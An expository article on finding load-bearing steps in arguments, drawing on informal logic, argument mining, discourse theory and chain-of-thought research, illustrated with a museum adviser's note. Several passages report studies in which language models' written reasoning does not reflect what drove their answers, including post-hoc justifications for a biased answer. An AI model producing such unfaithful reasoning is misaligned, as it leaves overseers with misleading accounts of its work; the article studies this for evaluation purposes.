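# Identifying load-bearing steps in natural-language reasoning outside formal domains

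## What it means for a step to carry a conclusion

The load-bearing steps in a piece of reasoning are the statements its conclusion depends on. A medical case note, court judgment or policy memo may run to dozens of sentences, but often its conclusion depends on only a handful of them, and a reader could delete the rest without changing the case much. Philosophers and teachers of logic have long studied how to find these steps, mainly to help people assess arguments. Computer scientists took up the problem more recently because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) now write out long reasoning before they answer, and anyone checking an answer has to decide which lines to check.

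A *step* is one unit of a reasoning text, usually a sentence or clause, that makes one claim or one move. Suppose a dealer offers a museum a picture as a work of the 1650s, and the museum's adviser replies in eight steps:

1. The picture is a handsome Dutch still life.
2. A specialist judged it a later work.
3. Its blue is Prussian blue, first made around 1706.
4. The blue lies beneath the oldest varnish.
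5. Another picture from this dealer proved to be a later copy.
6. So it was not painted in the 1650s.
7. The museum wants only a picture from the 1650s.
8. So it should not buy this one.

Most readers see at once that step 1 doesn't support the advice and that steps 3 and 4 support it a good deal. We need some definitions to explain why in a way that would also apply to an argument of two hundred sentences.

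### Arguments and their parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the *premises*, support another, the *conclusion*. Step 7 is a premise and step 8 is the conclusion. Step 6 plays both roles, since it follows from the evidence about the picture and supports the advice not to buy. Logicians call such a step an *intermediate conclusion*. According to the encyclopedia's *Informal Logic*, a complex argument can have tens or hundreds of premises and usually runs in layers, from the first premises through intermediate conclusions to a main one. The same entry calls digressions and repetitions that play no part in the reasoning "noise", and analysts discard them before assessing the argument. Step 1 is noise, and if it bears on the purchase at all, it is a mild reason to buy.

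Premises can support a conclusion more or less firmly. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and adding premises cannot make the argument invalid. The inference from steps 6 and 7 to step 8 is close to valid, assuming a museum should not buy what it does not want. The inference from step 2 to step 6 is weaker, because specialists make mistakes. It is *defeasible*, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but new information can remove that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid.

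The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can do this. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as a bill of sale from 1655 that describes this very picture. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion. For example, learning that a restorer replaced the original varnish in the nineteenth century would not show when the artist painted the picture, but it would mean that the blue under the varnish could be the restorer's. How much the conclusion rests on a step therefore depends on what else the reader knows. If the specialist in step 2 turns out to be paid by a rival dealer, step 6 has to rest mostly on steps 3 and 4.

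Philosophers disagree about how much everyday argument is defeasible. Some regard deduction as the exception outside mathematics, while others still treat deductive validity as the main test of a good argument. A defender of the second view can always make the inference from step 2 valid by adding a premise, such as "this specialist is right about this picture". The doubt then applies to the new premise instead of the inference. This makes little practical difference to someone looking for load-bearing steps, because the conclusion is exactly as doubtful as before.

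### Two senses of "load-bearing"

A step is *load-bearing in the argument* if removing it would leave the conclusion with clearly less support. This depends on the text and its subject matter, not on who wrote the text.

When a language model wrote the reasoning, a step can also be load-bearing in a causal sense. A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before or with its answer, and a step in that chain is *load-bearing for the model* when changing the step would change the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use the term in this sense. The two senses may pick out different steps, because reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) pointed out early on.

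A recent paper puts the difference in mathematical form. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, start from the meaning of the text. For the answer Y they take a smallest set S of earlier steps from which, together with the question q, one can derive Y. In the adviser's note, S for step 8 is steps 6 and 7. They then measure how strongly the model's answer depends on everything it wrote before, using mutual information (I), the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This quantity splits into two parts:

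I(Y; all steps | q) = I(Y; S | q) + I(Y; remaining steps | q, S)

The first part is dependence that the argument accounts for. The second is whatever the model draws from the other steps once S is fixed. Suppose a model had written the adviser's note, and its verdict changed when someone rewrote the remark about the dealer's other picture but left steps 6 and 7 as they were. That change would belong to the second part, which Liu and colleagues count as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-hop questions (those that need several facts in sequence), a larger unfaithful part was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions but had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model relied on the steps that justify it.

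The definition fits less well when an argument supports a conclusion in more than one way. Step 6 arguably has two smallest sets of supporting steps, step 2 alone and steps 3 and 4 together. The analyst must choose one set, and a model that relied on the other would then look unfaithful even though its reason was good.

Each sense occurs without the other in real chains of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. The premise about hemispheres carries that argument, because without it the text establishes only that the two places are far apart. When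 the researchers reversed the question, the same premise implied Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, it left out the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The premise therefore seems to have carried the written argument without determining the model's answer.

This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody removed the premise from the first chain to see whether the answer would change. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that rewording a question may simply lead the model to recall different facts. They favour the explanation that the model is biased towards one answer and then produces reasons for it, partly because they could detect some of this bias in the model's internal state before the reasoning began.

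The opposite case comes from a geometry problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). Partway through a long solution, the model wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The researchers had the model finish the solution many times from just before this remark and from just after it. The share of attempts that reached the model's eventual, correct answer rose from about 52% to about 94%, because the remark led the model to find a sign error. An earlier remark in almost the same words, about a possible mistake in the problem setup, changed nothing. The remark about point A was load-bearing for the model, but it is hard to call it load-bearing in the argument, because a finished solution can give the right coordinates for point A without mentioning the suspicion that led to them.

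These are single cases, but there are signs that the gap is more general. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. A model that settled on "do not buy" at step 2 might still write steps 3 and 4, which are better evidence than step 2.

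Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, compared the two senses directly. They trained four small models to forget the content of one step at a time and recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell. For a sample of 100 cases, they also asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the step supported the answer. The correlation between the two was 0.15, or 0.27 once they left out steps whose removal had made the answer more likely. The method may explain some of that weakness, because if a model has several good routes to an answer, forgetting one doesn't lower the answer's probability, and a step the model used appears unused. Even so, correlations this low give little reason to substitute either measure for the other.

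### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the reasoning is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the two must be kept separate. In its example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome because, unlike an obviously bad one, it gives the judge no reason to distrust it.

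They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Someone who already understands how the model reached its answer does not need the explanation, and someone who doesn't can only report whether it sounds right. This is a sound objection to using human ratings as evidence about the model, but it does not apply to human ratings of the argument. A conservator is well placed to judge whether step 4 supports step 6, because that depends on facts about paint and varnish.

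A step can also be plausible but give the conclusion little support. Step 5, the story of the dealer's other picture, may sway a committee more than it should, because it casts some doubt on the dealer but gives little information about this canvas.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. The degree is still difficult to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions can vary with the task and the model, and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

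### Why proofs and programs are easier

In mathematics and programming, a simple test for a load-bearing step is to remove it and see whether the result still holds. The test takes almost no effort in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof must establish or import everything it uses, and the checker either accepts or rejects it.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built this test into a program that searches for Lean proofs. After finding a proof, the program tries removing each step that has others below it. It rechecks the affected part, keeps the cut if the proof still holds, and starts again from the beginning, because one cut can make another possible. In one representative run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. A tool in *AXLE* (2026), a set of online utilities for Lean, likewise deletes intermediate claims that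 nothing later refers to, and undoes the change if an error appears.

The Lean mathematics library mathlib has a similar automatic check for assumptions that a theorem states but never uses. As Pechersky, Agnew and Wieser (2022) discussed on the Lean community's forum, the check misses assumptions that are used but are stronger than the proof needs. If a theorem assumes a group (a structure in which every element has an inverse) but its proof needs only a monoid (in which elements may lack inverses), the check still counts the assumption as used. A mathematician can detect this by substituting the weaker assumption and checking the proof again.

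Programmers do something similar when they delete a line and rerun the tests. The result is less certain, since tests cover only some of what a program might do, but the check is quick and anyone can repeat it.

The adviser's note has no checker, and the first obstacle to a deletion test is that the note omits a premise. To get from steps 3 and 4 to step 6, a reader must assume that the paint under the oldest varnish belongs to the original picture, which the note never states. An argument that needs such an *unstated premise* is called an *enthymeme*. A proof would fail to check if a step it needed were deleted, but the note still reads smoothly without step 4, because most readers will assume without noticing that the blue is as old as the rest of the picture.

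Deleting a step from a prose argument also seldom turns a good argument into a bad one. It usually makes the conclusion somewhat less likely, and someone has to decide how much less likely counts as "clearly" less likely. In some arguments, no single reason is meant to be decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic describes a murder case that rests on a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening e-mail, each suggestive but not conclusive. Without the e-mail, the case is weaker, but a jury might still convict.

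The third difficulty is *redundancy*, where several steps could each carry the conclusion, so removing any one of them changes nothing. If the specialist is trustworthy, step 2 may be enough for step 6, and so may steps 3 and 4 together. The pigment still dates the picture if only step 2 is deleted, and the specialist's verdict remains if only step 3 is. A reader who tried only single deletions would conclude that neither step matters, but deleting both leaves almost nothing except the story about the dealer. Kripner and Straka's program avoids this mistake by leaving each deleted step out when it tries the next deletion. This creates a different mistake, because whichever reason is deleted first looks dispensable and the one that is left looks essential.

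### When readers have to judge

Without a checker, the nearest thing to a standard is the judgment of careful readers, and careful readers disagree. A raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who label steps at random will also agree some of the time. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

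Expected agreement is the share of matching labels that chance alone would produce. Suppose two readers label 100 steps, each marks 30 as load-bearing, and they give the same label to 80. By chance, both would label 9% of the steps "load-bearing" (0.3 × 0.3) and 49% "not load-bearing" (0.7 × 0.7), so expected agreement is 0.58. The coefficient is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

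A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and above 0.8 very strong, though stricter researchers want about 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels. The two most common coefficients, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, differ mainly in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. Alpha also works with more than two readers and with missing labels.

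The first task is to divide the text into steps, map which steps support which others, and supply the unstated premises. The second is to measure how much support each step adds to the conclusion and collect readers' labels to check those measurements. Tests on the model follow, because judging whether its written reasoning is faithful requires comparing the steps that support the conclusion in the text with those that affect the model's answer.

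## Dividing a text into steps and mapping what supports what

An argument map shows which steps of a text support or attack which others. An analyst makes one by cutting the text into units, labelling each unit's role, drawing links between the units, and tracing those links back from the conclusion. If the map is right, any unit that the tracing doesn't reach gives the conclusion no support, so the analyst can set it aside before starting the slower work of judging how much the other units matter.

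### Tracing back from the conclusion

The museum adviser's note is already in eight units. Step 8 is the main conclusion, step 6 is an intermediate conclusion, and steps 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are premises. Step 1 only describes the picture. The support links run:

- from steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to step 6
- from steps 6 and 7 to step 8
- from step 5 to step 8 as well, because a dealer's earlier copy is some reason not to buy from that dealer at all

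The backward search starts at step 8 and collects the steps that link to it, which are 5, 6 and 7. It then does the same for each of those. Step 6 adds steps 2, 3 and 4, and steps 5 and 7 add nothing new. The search never reaches step 1, so step 1 is excluded.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure. Its program has a language model list the units that contribute to the argument and choose the main conclusion. It then gives the model the full text and asks which units support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the question with each of those units as the conclusion. Asking about one conclusion at a time is easier for the model than asking for the whole map at once. The program also rules out circular support, since a premise that rests on its own conclusion doesn't justify it.

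Two optional stages change which steps and links survive. In one, the program tries to attach units that the search missed. This can recover an overlooked premise, but it would also give the model a second chance to attach step 1 if that step had got past the first stage. The other stage, *transitive reduction*, deletes a direct link whenever an indirect path connects the same two units. In the adviser's note, it would delete the link from step 5 to step 8, because step 5 already reaches step 8 through step 6. The map becomes easier to read, but it no longer shows that the dealer's record would be a reason for caution even if the picture turned out to be genuine.

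### Clause, sentence or paragraph

The adviser's note was easy to map partly because its steps were already numbered. Most texts must first be divided into steps, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. It lists four methods that researchers use to divide the output of language models: cutting at every word fragment or sentence, cutting at paragraph breaks, training or prompting the model to insert special markers, and asking a model to divide the finished text.

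Arguments that people write are usually divided into sentences. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) labelled whole sentences unless one contained more than one part of an argument or the software had split it in the wrong place. Sentences are easy to find, but one sentence can contain several claims. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) found 199 claims in 113 sentences from research papers. Its annotators agreed well on whether a sentence made a claim (alpha 0.80) but less well on what the claim was about and what it asserted (0.46 to 0.65), partly because they read sentences with several claims differently. Deleting such a sentence to test whether the argument needs it removes all of its claims at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

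Cutting at clauses avoids this problem but creates others. A clause often makes little sense alone, so Pirozelli and colleagues' program can rewrite each unit to stand by itself, turning "its blue" into "the picture's blue". People also disagree about where clauses begin. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020), a study of student writing, some annotators included "because" or "I think that" in a unit and others left it out. Smaller units also mean more work, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of units, from 28 pairs for eight units to 120 for sixteen.

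Researchers most often divide chains of thought into paragraphs, since models tend to put a blank line between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses paragraphs but acknowledges that few researchers have tested the practice. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for it in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They sorted the paragraphs of models' mathematical reasoning into seventeen kinds of mental process, such as deduction or checking for errors, and 82.2% of paragraphs received exactly one label. When they split a sample of 100 chains of thought into sentences instead, they got about 1.63 times as many units, and the main patterns stayed broadly the same.

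That result is reassuring for counting kinds of thinking but less so for finding load-bearing steps, because a paragraph of pure deduction gets a single label even if it contains five inferences and only one of them matters. The adviser's whole note would fit in one paragraph, so its map would have one unit and no links.

Automatic cutting rules can have the same effect. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cut the text at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then merge any fragment shorter than 100 characters. Every step in the adviser's note is shorter than that, so the rule would merge the evidence about the pigment with the steps next to it. They designed the rule for long, wordy chains of thought, where this matters less.

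A reasonable compromise is to start with sentences and split one only when its clauses play different roles. Another is to divide the text at two levels. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of opinions from French citizen consultations, annotators first marked out each idea as a unit and then divided it into solutions, statements and premises. They often confused statements with premises. According to their instructions, the same words can play a different role depending on the rest of the unit. This difficulty also arises in other kinds of text.

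### Argument mining and the persuasive essays

*Argument mining* is the attempt to extract argument maps from text automatically. Researchers need maps made by people to train and score their programs. One widely used set, from Stab and Gurevych (2016), *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, covers 402 English essays from an online forum where students post their writing for feedback.

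Their scheme has three kinds of unit. The *major claim* is the author's standpoint on the topic, which usually appears in the introduction and again at the end. A *claim* is the central point of one argument for or against the major claim. A *premise* is a reason for or against a claim or another premise. Other text gets no label.

The resulting map is a tree with the major claim at its root. Each premise points to exactly one other unit, so no premise can support two claims. Stab and Gurevych argued that premises supporting several claims should be rare, because students learn to write essays by choosing a standpoint, collecting claims for it, and then looking for premises for each claim. The one study they knew of found such premises in 5.26% of arguments in political speeches. The adviser's note would not fit in this tree, because step 5 supports two steps.

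A sample essay in favour of cloning shows why a map needs attack links. The writer concedes that people could misuse cloning for military purposes, a claim that attacks the major claim. The writer then replies with the premise that such misuse is very unlikely, and supports it with a second premise, that countries share moral values. A search that followed only support links would miss both premises, although the essay's case is weaker without them. The search should therefore follow attack links too, and count them. A unit helps the conclusion if the path between them contains an even number of attacks, because the attacks cancel out, and counts against it if the number is odd.

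Three annotators independently labelled the same 80 essays, using a 31-page guide. Wambsganss and colleagues later used a similar scheme that left out the major claim on reviews that German-speaking business students wrote of each other's business models. Three annotators labelled 50 of those reviews, with much less agreement than on the essays.

| Part of the map | Essays: raw agreement | Essays: kappa | Student reviews: alpha |
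|---|---|---|---|
| Major claim | 97.9% | 0.877 | not in the scheme |
| Claim | 88.9% | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| Premise | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.51 |
| Support link | 92.3% | 0.708 | 0.49 |
| Attack link | 99.6% | 0.737 | too few to measure |

Annotators of the essays had more trouble with claims than with premises. Part of the gap between the two agreement coefficients comes from the correction for chance, since the raw agreement figures are less than three points apart. Solving the coefficient's formula for expected agreement gives about 0.70 for claims and 0.50 for premises. Claims appear in fewer sentences, so annotators who label at random would often agree that a sentence has none, and each real disagreement then lowers the coefficient more.

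The rest of the gap is genuine. When one annotator marked a sentence as a claim, another marked it as a claim only 52% of the time and as a premise 31% of the time. For premises, the second annotator concurred 84% of the time. The main reason is that a claim is a claim because of its position. It supports the major claim and has premises of its own, so an annotator has to understand the surrounding argument before labelling it. Wambsganss and colleagues give an example from a review of a delivery business:

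1. Customers would wait twice as long as usual for a parcel.
2. The company orders each product from the cheapest provider and packs it itself.
3. The company's business plan describes it packing and shipping the products.

The third sentence supports the second, and the second supports the first, so the first is the claim. If the reviewer had left out the first sentence, the second would have been the claim, with no change to its wording. Similarly, step 7 of the adviser's note would be a claim in Stab and Gurevych's scheme because it supports the major claim directly, even though it reads like a plain fact about what the museum wants.

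Major claims are easier because annotators know to look for them in introductions and conclusions, whereas claims can appear anywhere. Annotators also sometimes failed to split a sentence. One often labelled a whole sentence as a claim when it also contained a premise.

Confusing a claim with a premise does little harm to someone tracing back from the conclusion, because they follow the links and don't need the labels. Disagreement about links is more serious. When one annotator drew a support link, another drew the same link about 61% of the time in the essays and 35% of the time in the student reviews. If disagreements about different links were independent, a chain of two support links in one person's map would appear in another's about 37% of the time in the essays and 12% in the reviews.

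Professional writing is no easier to map. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (Wolska, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2024), two political scientists mapped an article by the international-relations theorist Kenneth Waltz sentence by sentence. In 140 cases, one saw a link between two claims and the other didn't. They later settled all 140 by discussion, usually in favour of the one with more practice. In only seven cases did one see support where the other saw an attack. People seem to find it much harder to decide whether two statements are connected than whether one supports or attacks the other.

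A search for support in Waltz's article can also run out of links quickly. Of its 641 sentences, 603 belonged to the argument, but only 26% of those had any support in the text. In the German reviews, 46% of claims had no stated premise. Wolska and colleagues suggest that Waltz took the missing reasons to be common knowledge. They also looked for links only within paragraphs, so their map doesn't connect the article's main conclusion to evidence several pages earlier. A unit without links may therefore be noise, or it may depend on something unstated or stated elsewhere.

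### ReasoningFlow: a map for chains of thought

Long chains of thought contain plans, abandoned plans, checks of earlier results, expressions of doubt and fresh starts, all of which are rare in essays. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for this kind of text. It treats each sentence as one step but splits a sentence when two of its clauses do different jobs. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes an inference and a plan.

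The scheme has eight types of step, besides a separate label for the user's question:

- *Reasoning* derives something new from earlier steps.
- *Planning* announces what comes next.
- *Reflection* passes judgment on earlier steps, as in "This seems off."
- *Fact* brings in outside knowledge.
- *Restatement* repeats something without adding to it.
- *Assumption* introduces a premise that may be false, for example to derive a contradiction from it.
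- *Example* gives an instance of a general idea.
- *Conclusion* gives a final answer, or one that the model puts forward along the way.

Fourteen types of link connect the steps, in four groups.

| Group | Link types |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate* (original to repetition), *elaborate-fact* (general fact to a more specific one), *exemplify* (idea to example) |
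| Plan | *proceed* (what prompts a plan to the plan), *verify* (a step to the plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to smaller plan), *backtrack* (plan to an alternative plan) |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain* (a step to a remark approving, rejecting or doubting it) |
| Validate | *support* (a step to a later one that reaches the same result independently), *attack* (a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it) |

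Readers familiar with argument mining may misread the relation names. *Infer* is the ordinary relation between a premise and its conclusion, while *support* applies only when two steps reach the same statement separately.

Lee and colleagues map reasoning as a *directed acyclic graph*, in which a step can have any number of links in and out, as long as no path leads back to where it started. A model often uses a result several times or combines results from separate lines of work, and a tree that gives each premise one target can't represent that reuse. A tree always has one link fewer than it has steps, but their maps average between 1.3 and 2.0 links per step, so forcing them into trees would mean deleting between about a quarter and a half of the links. The trees that linguists use for rhetorical structure also forbid links to cross, and Lee and colleagues estimate that this rule would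 remove about 42.6% of their links.

Banfi and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model's answer was right from the shape of its reasoning, without the words. Using graphs, the program predicted correctly for 65% to 71% of answers, depending on the model, which was about two percentage points better than an earlier method that used trees. The gain is small, but it suggests that the links a tree leaves out carry some information.

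Two of ReasoningFlow's rules suit a model working out an answer better than a person defending one. First, every link runs from an earlier step to a later one. This is natural for a model that produces its text in order, but many writers state a conclusion and then give the reasons, as the students did in their essays. The rule excludes links from a later premise to an earlier conclusion. Second, the instructions for cutting the text automatically keep a sentence whole when its premise follows its conclusion. In the example given, a sentence opposes a ban on cigarettes "since" cigarettes bring in tax. Because the sentence is kept as one unit, the map doesn't show the argument inside it. An analyst would have to change both rules to apply ReasoningFlow to a court judgment.

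### How reliable are the links?

Human annotators reached an alpha of 0.919 on the links, far above the link figures for the essays and the student reviews. On the types of step they reached 0.885, about level with the best figure for the essays (0.877, for major claims). But the conditions were favourable. The test covered 31 chains of thought about mathematics, physics and chemistry, all from one model. Four of the scheme's authors did the annotation, two per text. One author had already divided the texts into steps, so disagreements about step boundaries couldn't lower the score. By contrast, two of Stab and Gurevych's three annotators learned the task only by reading the guide, and they had to find the boundaries themselves.

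It is also easier to tell what follows from what in a calculation than in a policy argument. Lee and colleagues' larger collection of 1,260 chains of thought does include arguments, in which five models chose a side on 24 debatable statements, such as one about prohibiting flag burning, and gave reasons. But programs labelled that whole collection, and nobody has measured how well two people agree on the links in its arguments. The figure of 0.919 is therefore weak evidence about medicine, law or ethics.

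Programs did much worse than people on links. Lee and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of a program's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds. The best program scored 0.865 on step types but only 0.646 on links, even when given the human division into steps. Its alpha on links, measured against the human labels, was 0.677. After repeated technical failures, Lee and colleagues labeled 289 of the 1,260 texts with a cheaper model that scored 0.583 on links.

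One person then reviewed and corrected 30 automatic maps, and this time the links scored 0.869. This score isn't comparable with the lower ones, because a reviewer who starts from a finished map is likely to leave doubtful links unchanged. Lee and colleagues expect a map drawn from scratch to agree less with the program's.

### What happens to mistakes

Lee and colleagues used maps of this kind to study how often a mistake in a chain of thought reaches the answer. They had a language model judge each reasoning step in two sets of problems, one in contest mathematics and one in graduate-level science, then used the links to check whether each faulty step led to the final answer.

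For three models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of erroneous steps didn't connect to the final answer, 14.4% connected to a wrong final answer, and 6.0% connected to a correct one. These figures are unweighted averages over six combinations of model and problem set, some of which contain far more errors than others. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives about 83%, 11% and 6%. The share of unconnected errors ranged from 64% to 89% across the six combinations.

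Errors are usually unconnected because the model changed course. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand. In 40% of them the model had abandoned the approach, and in another third it had noticed and corrected the mistake. Others were part of reasoning from an assumption that the model later rejected, or were irrelevant facts. The program had missed a link in only 10% of the cases.

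These proportions don't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training for long reasoning, made 83 errors on the mathematics problems, and 63% of them led to a wrong answer. A model that writes a short solution and never revises it has fewer places to make a mistake that doesn't affect the answer.

The judge that flagged the errors also made mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked 153 of the errors it flagged and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly errors and 20% weren't errors. The finding that most errors go unused looks reliable, because the share only changed from 89.3% to 89.7% when a different model drew the links for one set of texts. The effect of the remaining errors is less certain. With the first model's links, 7.0% of errors in those texts led to wrong answers and 3.7% to right ones, but with the second model's links the figures were 1.1% and 9.2%.

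None of this applies directly to informal argument. A debate about flag burning has no answer key, so nobody can count the errors that led to a wrong answer. For such texts, Lee and colleagues matched each step to similar arguments that people had already rated for quality, which shows whether a step is persuasive but not whether the conclusion would hold without it.

### Why a connected step may not matter much

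The error figures also show that a connected step isn't necessarily load-bearing. If the answer depended on every connected step, a mistake in one would usually make it wrong, but about a third of the errors that connected to a final answer connected to a correct one. Some of those answers were probably lucky, since the science problems were multiple choice and a flawed argument can still lead to the right option. In other cases the judge may have flagged a sound step. But the answer may also have rested on other grounds, which would make the faulty step unnecessary.

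A link on the map shows that one step bears on another, but not how much. In the adviser's note, steps 3 and 5 each link directly to step 6, so they look equally important on the map. But steps 3 and 4 together nearly settle the date of the picture, while step 5 is only the claim that this dealer once had a copy.

In *REASONINGFLOW* (2025), Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues described an earlier version of the scheme, in which each step must have links from whatever explains its pronouns and symbols, so that a reader can check the step without the rest of the text. They proposed tracing back from the answer to find the steps it needed. In the adviser's note, step 2 ("A specialist judged it a later work") would need a link from step 1, because step 1 says what "it" is. Tracing back from the conclusion would then include step 1, even though step 1 gives no reason to accept the conclusion. Rewriting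 step 2 as "A specialist judged the picture a later work" would remove the need for the link. An analyst looking for support should therefore resolve the pronouns first and keep links that help a reader understand a step separate from links that give a reason to believe it.

A map of the text also can't show what the model relied on. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. The measure predicted the links barely better than picking the nearest steps did.

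To address the problem of weight, Banfi and colleagues have a language model score the importance of each link from 0 to 10. This would separate step 3 from step 5, but the model scores one pair of steps at a time, and whether a step is redundant depends on what other support is available. The specialist's verdict and the pigment evidence could both earn high scores for their links to step 6, even though the adviser could drop either one and still have a good case.

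## What discourse relations show about which statements matter

An argument map records only support and attack. Linguists describe texts with a much larger set of links in meaning between two stretches of text, called *discourse relations*, such as cause, contrast, condition or elaboration. They occur in recipes and news reports as well as in arguments, and researchers have labelled tens of thousands of them by hand. Under one of the main theories, annotators also mark which of two related stretches is more central to the text. These marks can't be used directly as a list of load-bearing steps, because the evidence for a claim is usually marked as less central.

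### Nuclei and satellites

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) grew out of a project on computer-generated text at the University of Southern California in the early 1980s. The team had found no account of text structure detailed enough to guide a program. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) set out the standard version. An analyst divides a text into units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units with a relation, then joins the resulting spans in the same way until one tree covers the whole text. In 21 of the 24 original relations, one span is the *nucleus*, which is more central to the writer's purposes, and the other is the *satellite*. The remaining three (Sequence, Contrast and Joint) connect spans of equal rank.

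The relation closest to argument is Evidence. Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis*, define it by three conditions:

- The reader might not believe the nucleus as firmly as the writer would like.
- The reader believes the satellite or will find it credible.
- Understanding the satellite increases the reader's belief in the nucleus.

Their example comes from a letter to the computer magazine *BYTE*. The nucleus is the writer's claim that a published income-tax program works. The satellite describes a test in which the program's result matched the writer's own calculation to the penny. The analyst can't question the writer or the original readers, and so claims only that this account of the writer's purpose is plausible.

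Mann and Thompson supported the distinction between nuclei and satellites with an observation that Stede describes in *RST Revisited*. If someone deletes the satellites from a text, the rest still gives an idea of what the text is about and often conveys its main message, but deleting the nuclei leaves an incoherent series of statements. The computer scientist Daniel Marcu later turned this into a ranking. He counted the satellite links between each unit and the top of the tree, and ranked the units with the fewest as the most important. Marcu wanted to produce summaries automatically, and the ranking suits that purpose well.

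### Why a nucleus need not be load-bearing

In the museum adviser's note, step 6 ("So it was not painted in the 1650s") is the nucleus of an Evidence relation. Its satellites are the specialist's verdict in step 2, the pigment evidence in steps 3 and 4, and the dealer's record in step 5. Step 6 with its evidence is one satellite of the advice in step 8, and step 7 is another. Step 1, which introduces the picture, is a Background satellite of everything after it. Other trees are possible, but this one follows the definitions closely.

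Deleting every satellite leaves only step 8, "So it should not buy this one." The committee would still get the recommendation but would have no reason to accept it. Deleting only steps 2 to 5 has a similar effect. The remaining steps are that the picture isn't from the 1650s, that the museum wants only a picture from the 1650s, and that it should not buy this one. They read smoothly together, but nothing in them supports the claim about the date.

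If the adviser instead deletes step 6 and keeps steps 3 and 4, the note becomes slightly abrupt, but a reader who learns that the blue didn't exist before about 1706 can still work out the missing conclusion. Deleting the nucleus therefore damages this argument less than deleting its satellites. Marcu's ranking also puts the steps in the wrong order. Step 1 has one satellite link above it, the same as steps 6 and 7, while steps 3 and 4 have two, so the remark that the picture is handsome ranks above the evidence about the pigment.

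The deletion observation concerns whether a reader can still follow the text and get its point, whereas the test for a load-bearing step is whether the reader still has grounds to believe the conclusion without it. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* describes a claim as more essential to a text than "the particular evidence" for it, and one reason is that a writer can often swap one piece of evidence for another without changing the text's purpose. The adviser could have cited a canvas-maker's stamp instead of the pigment. But the committee has only the evidence in the note, and without that evidence it has no reason to believe step 6.

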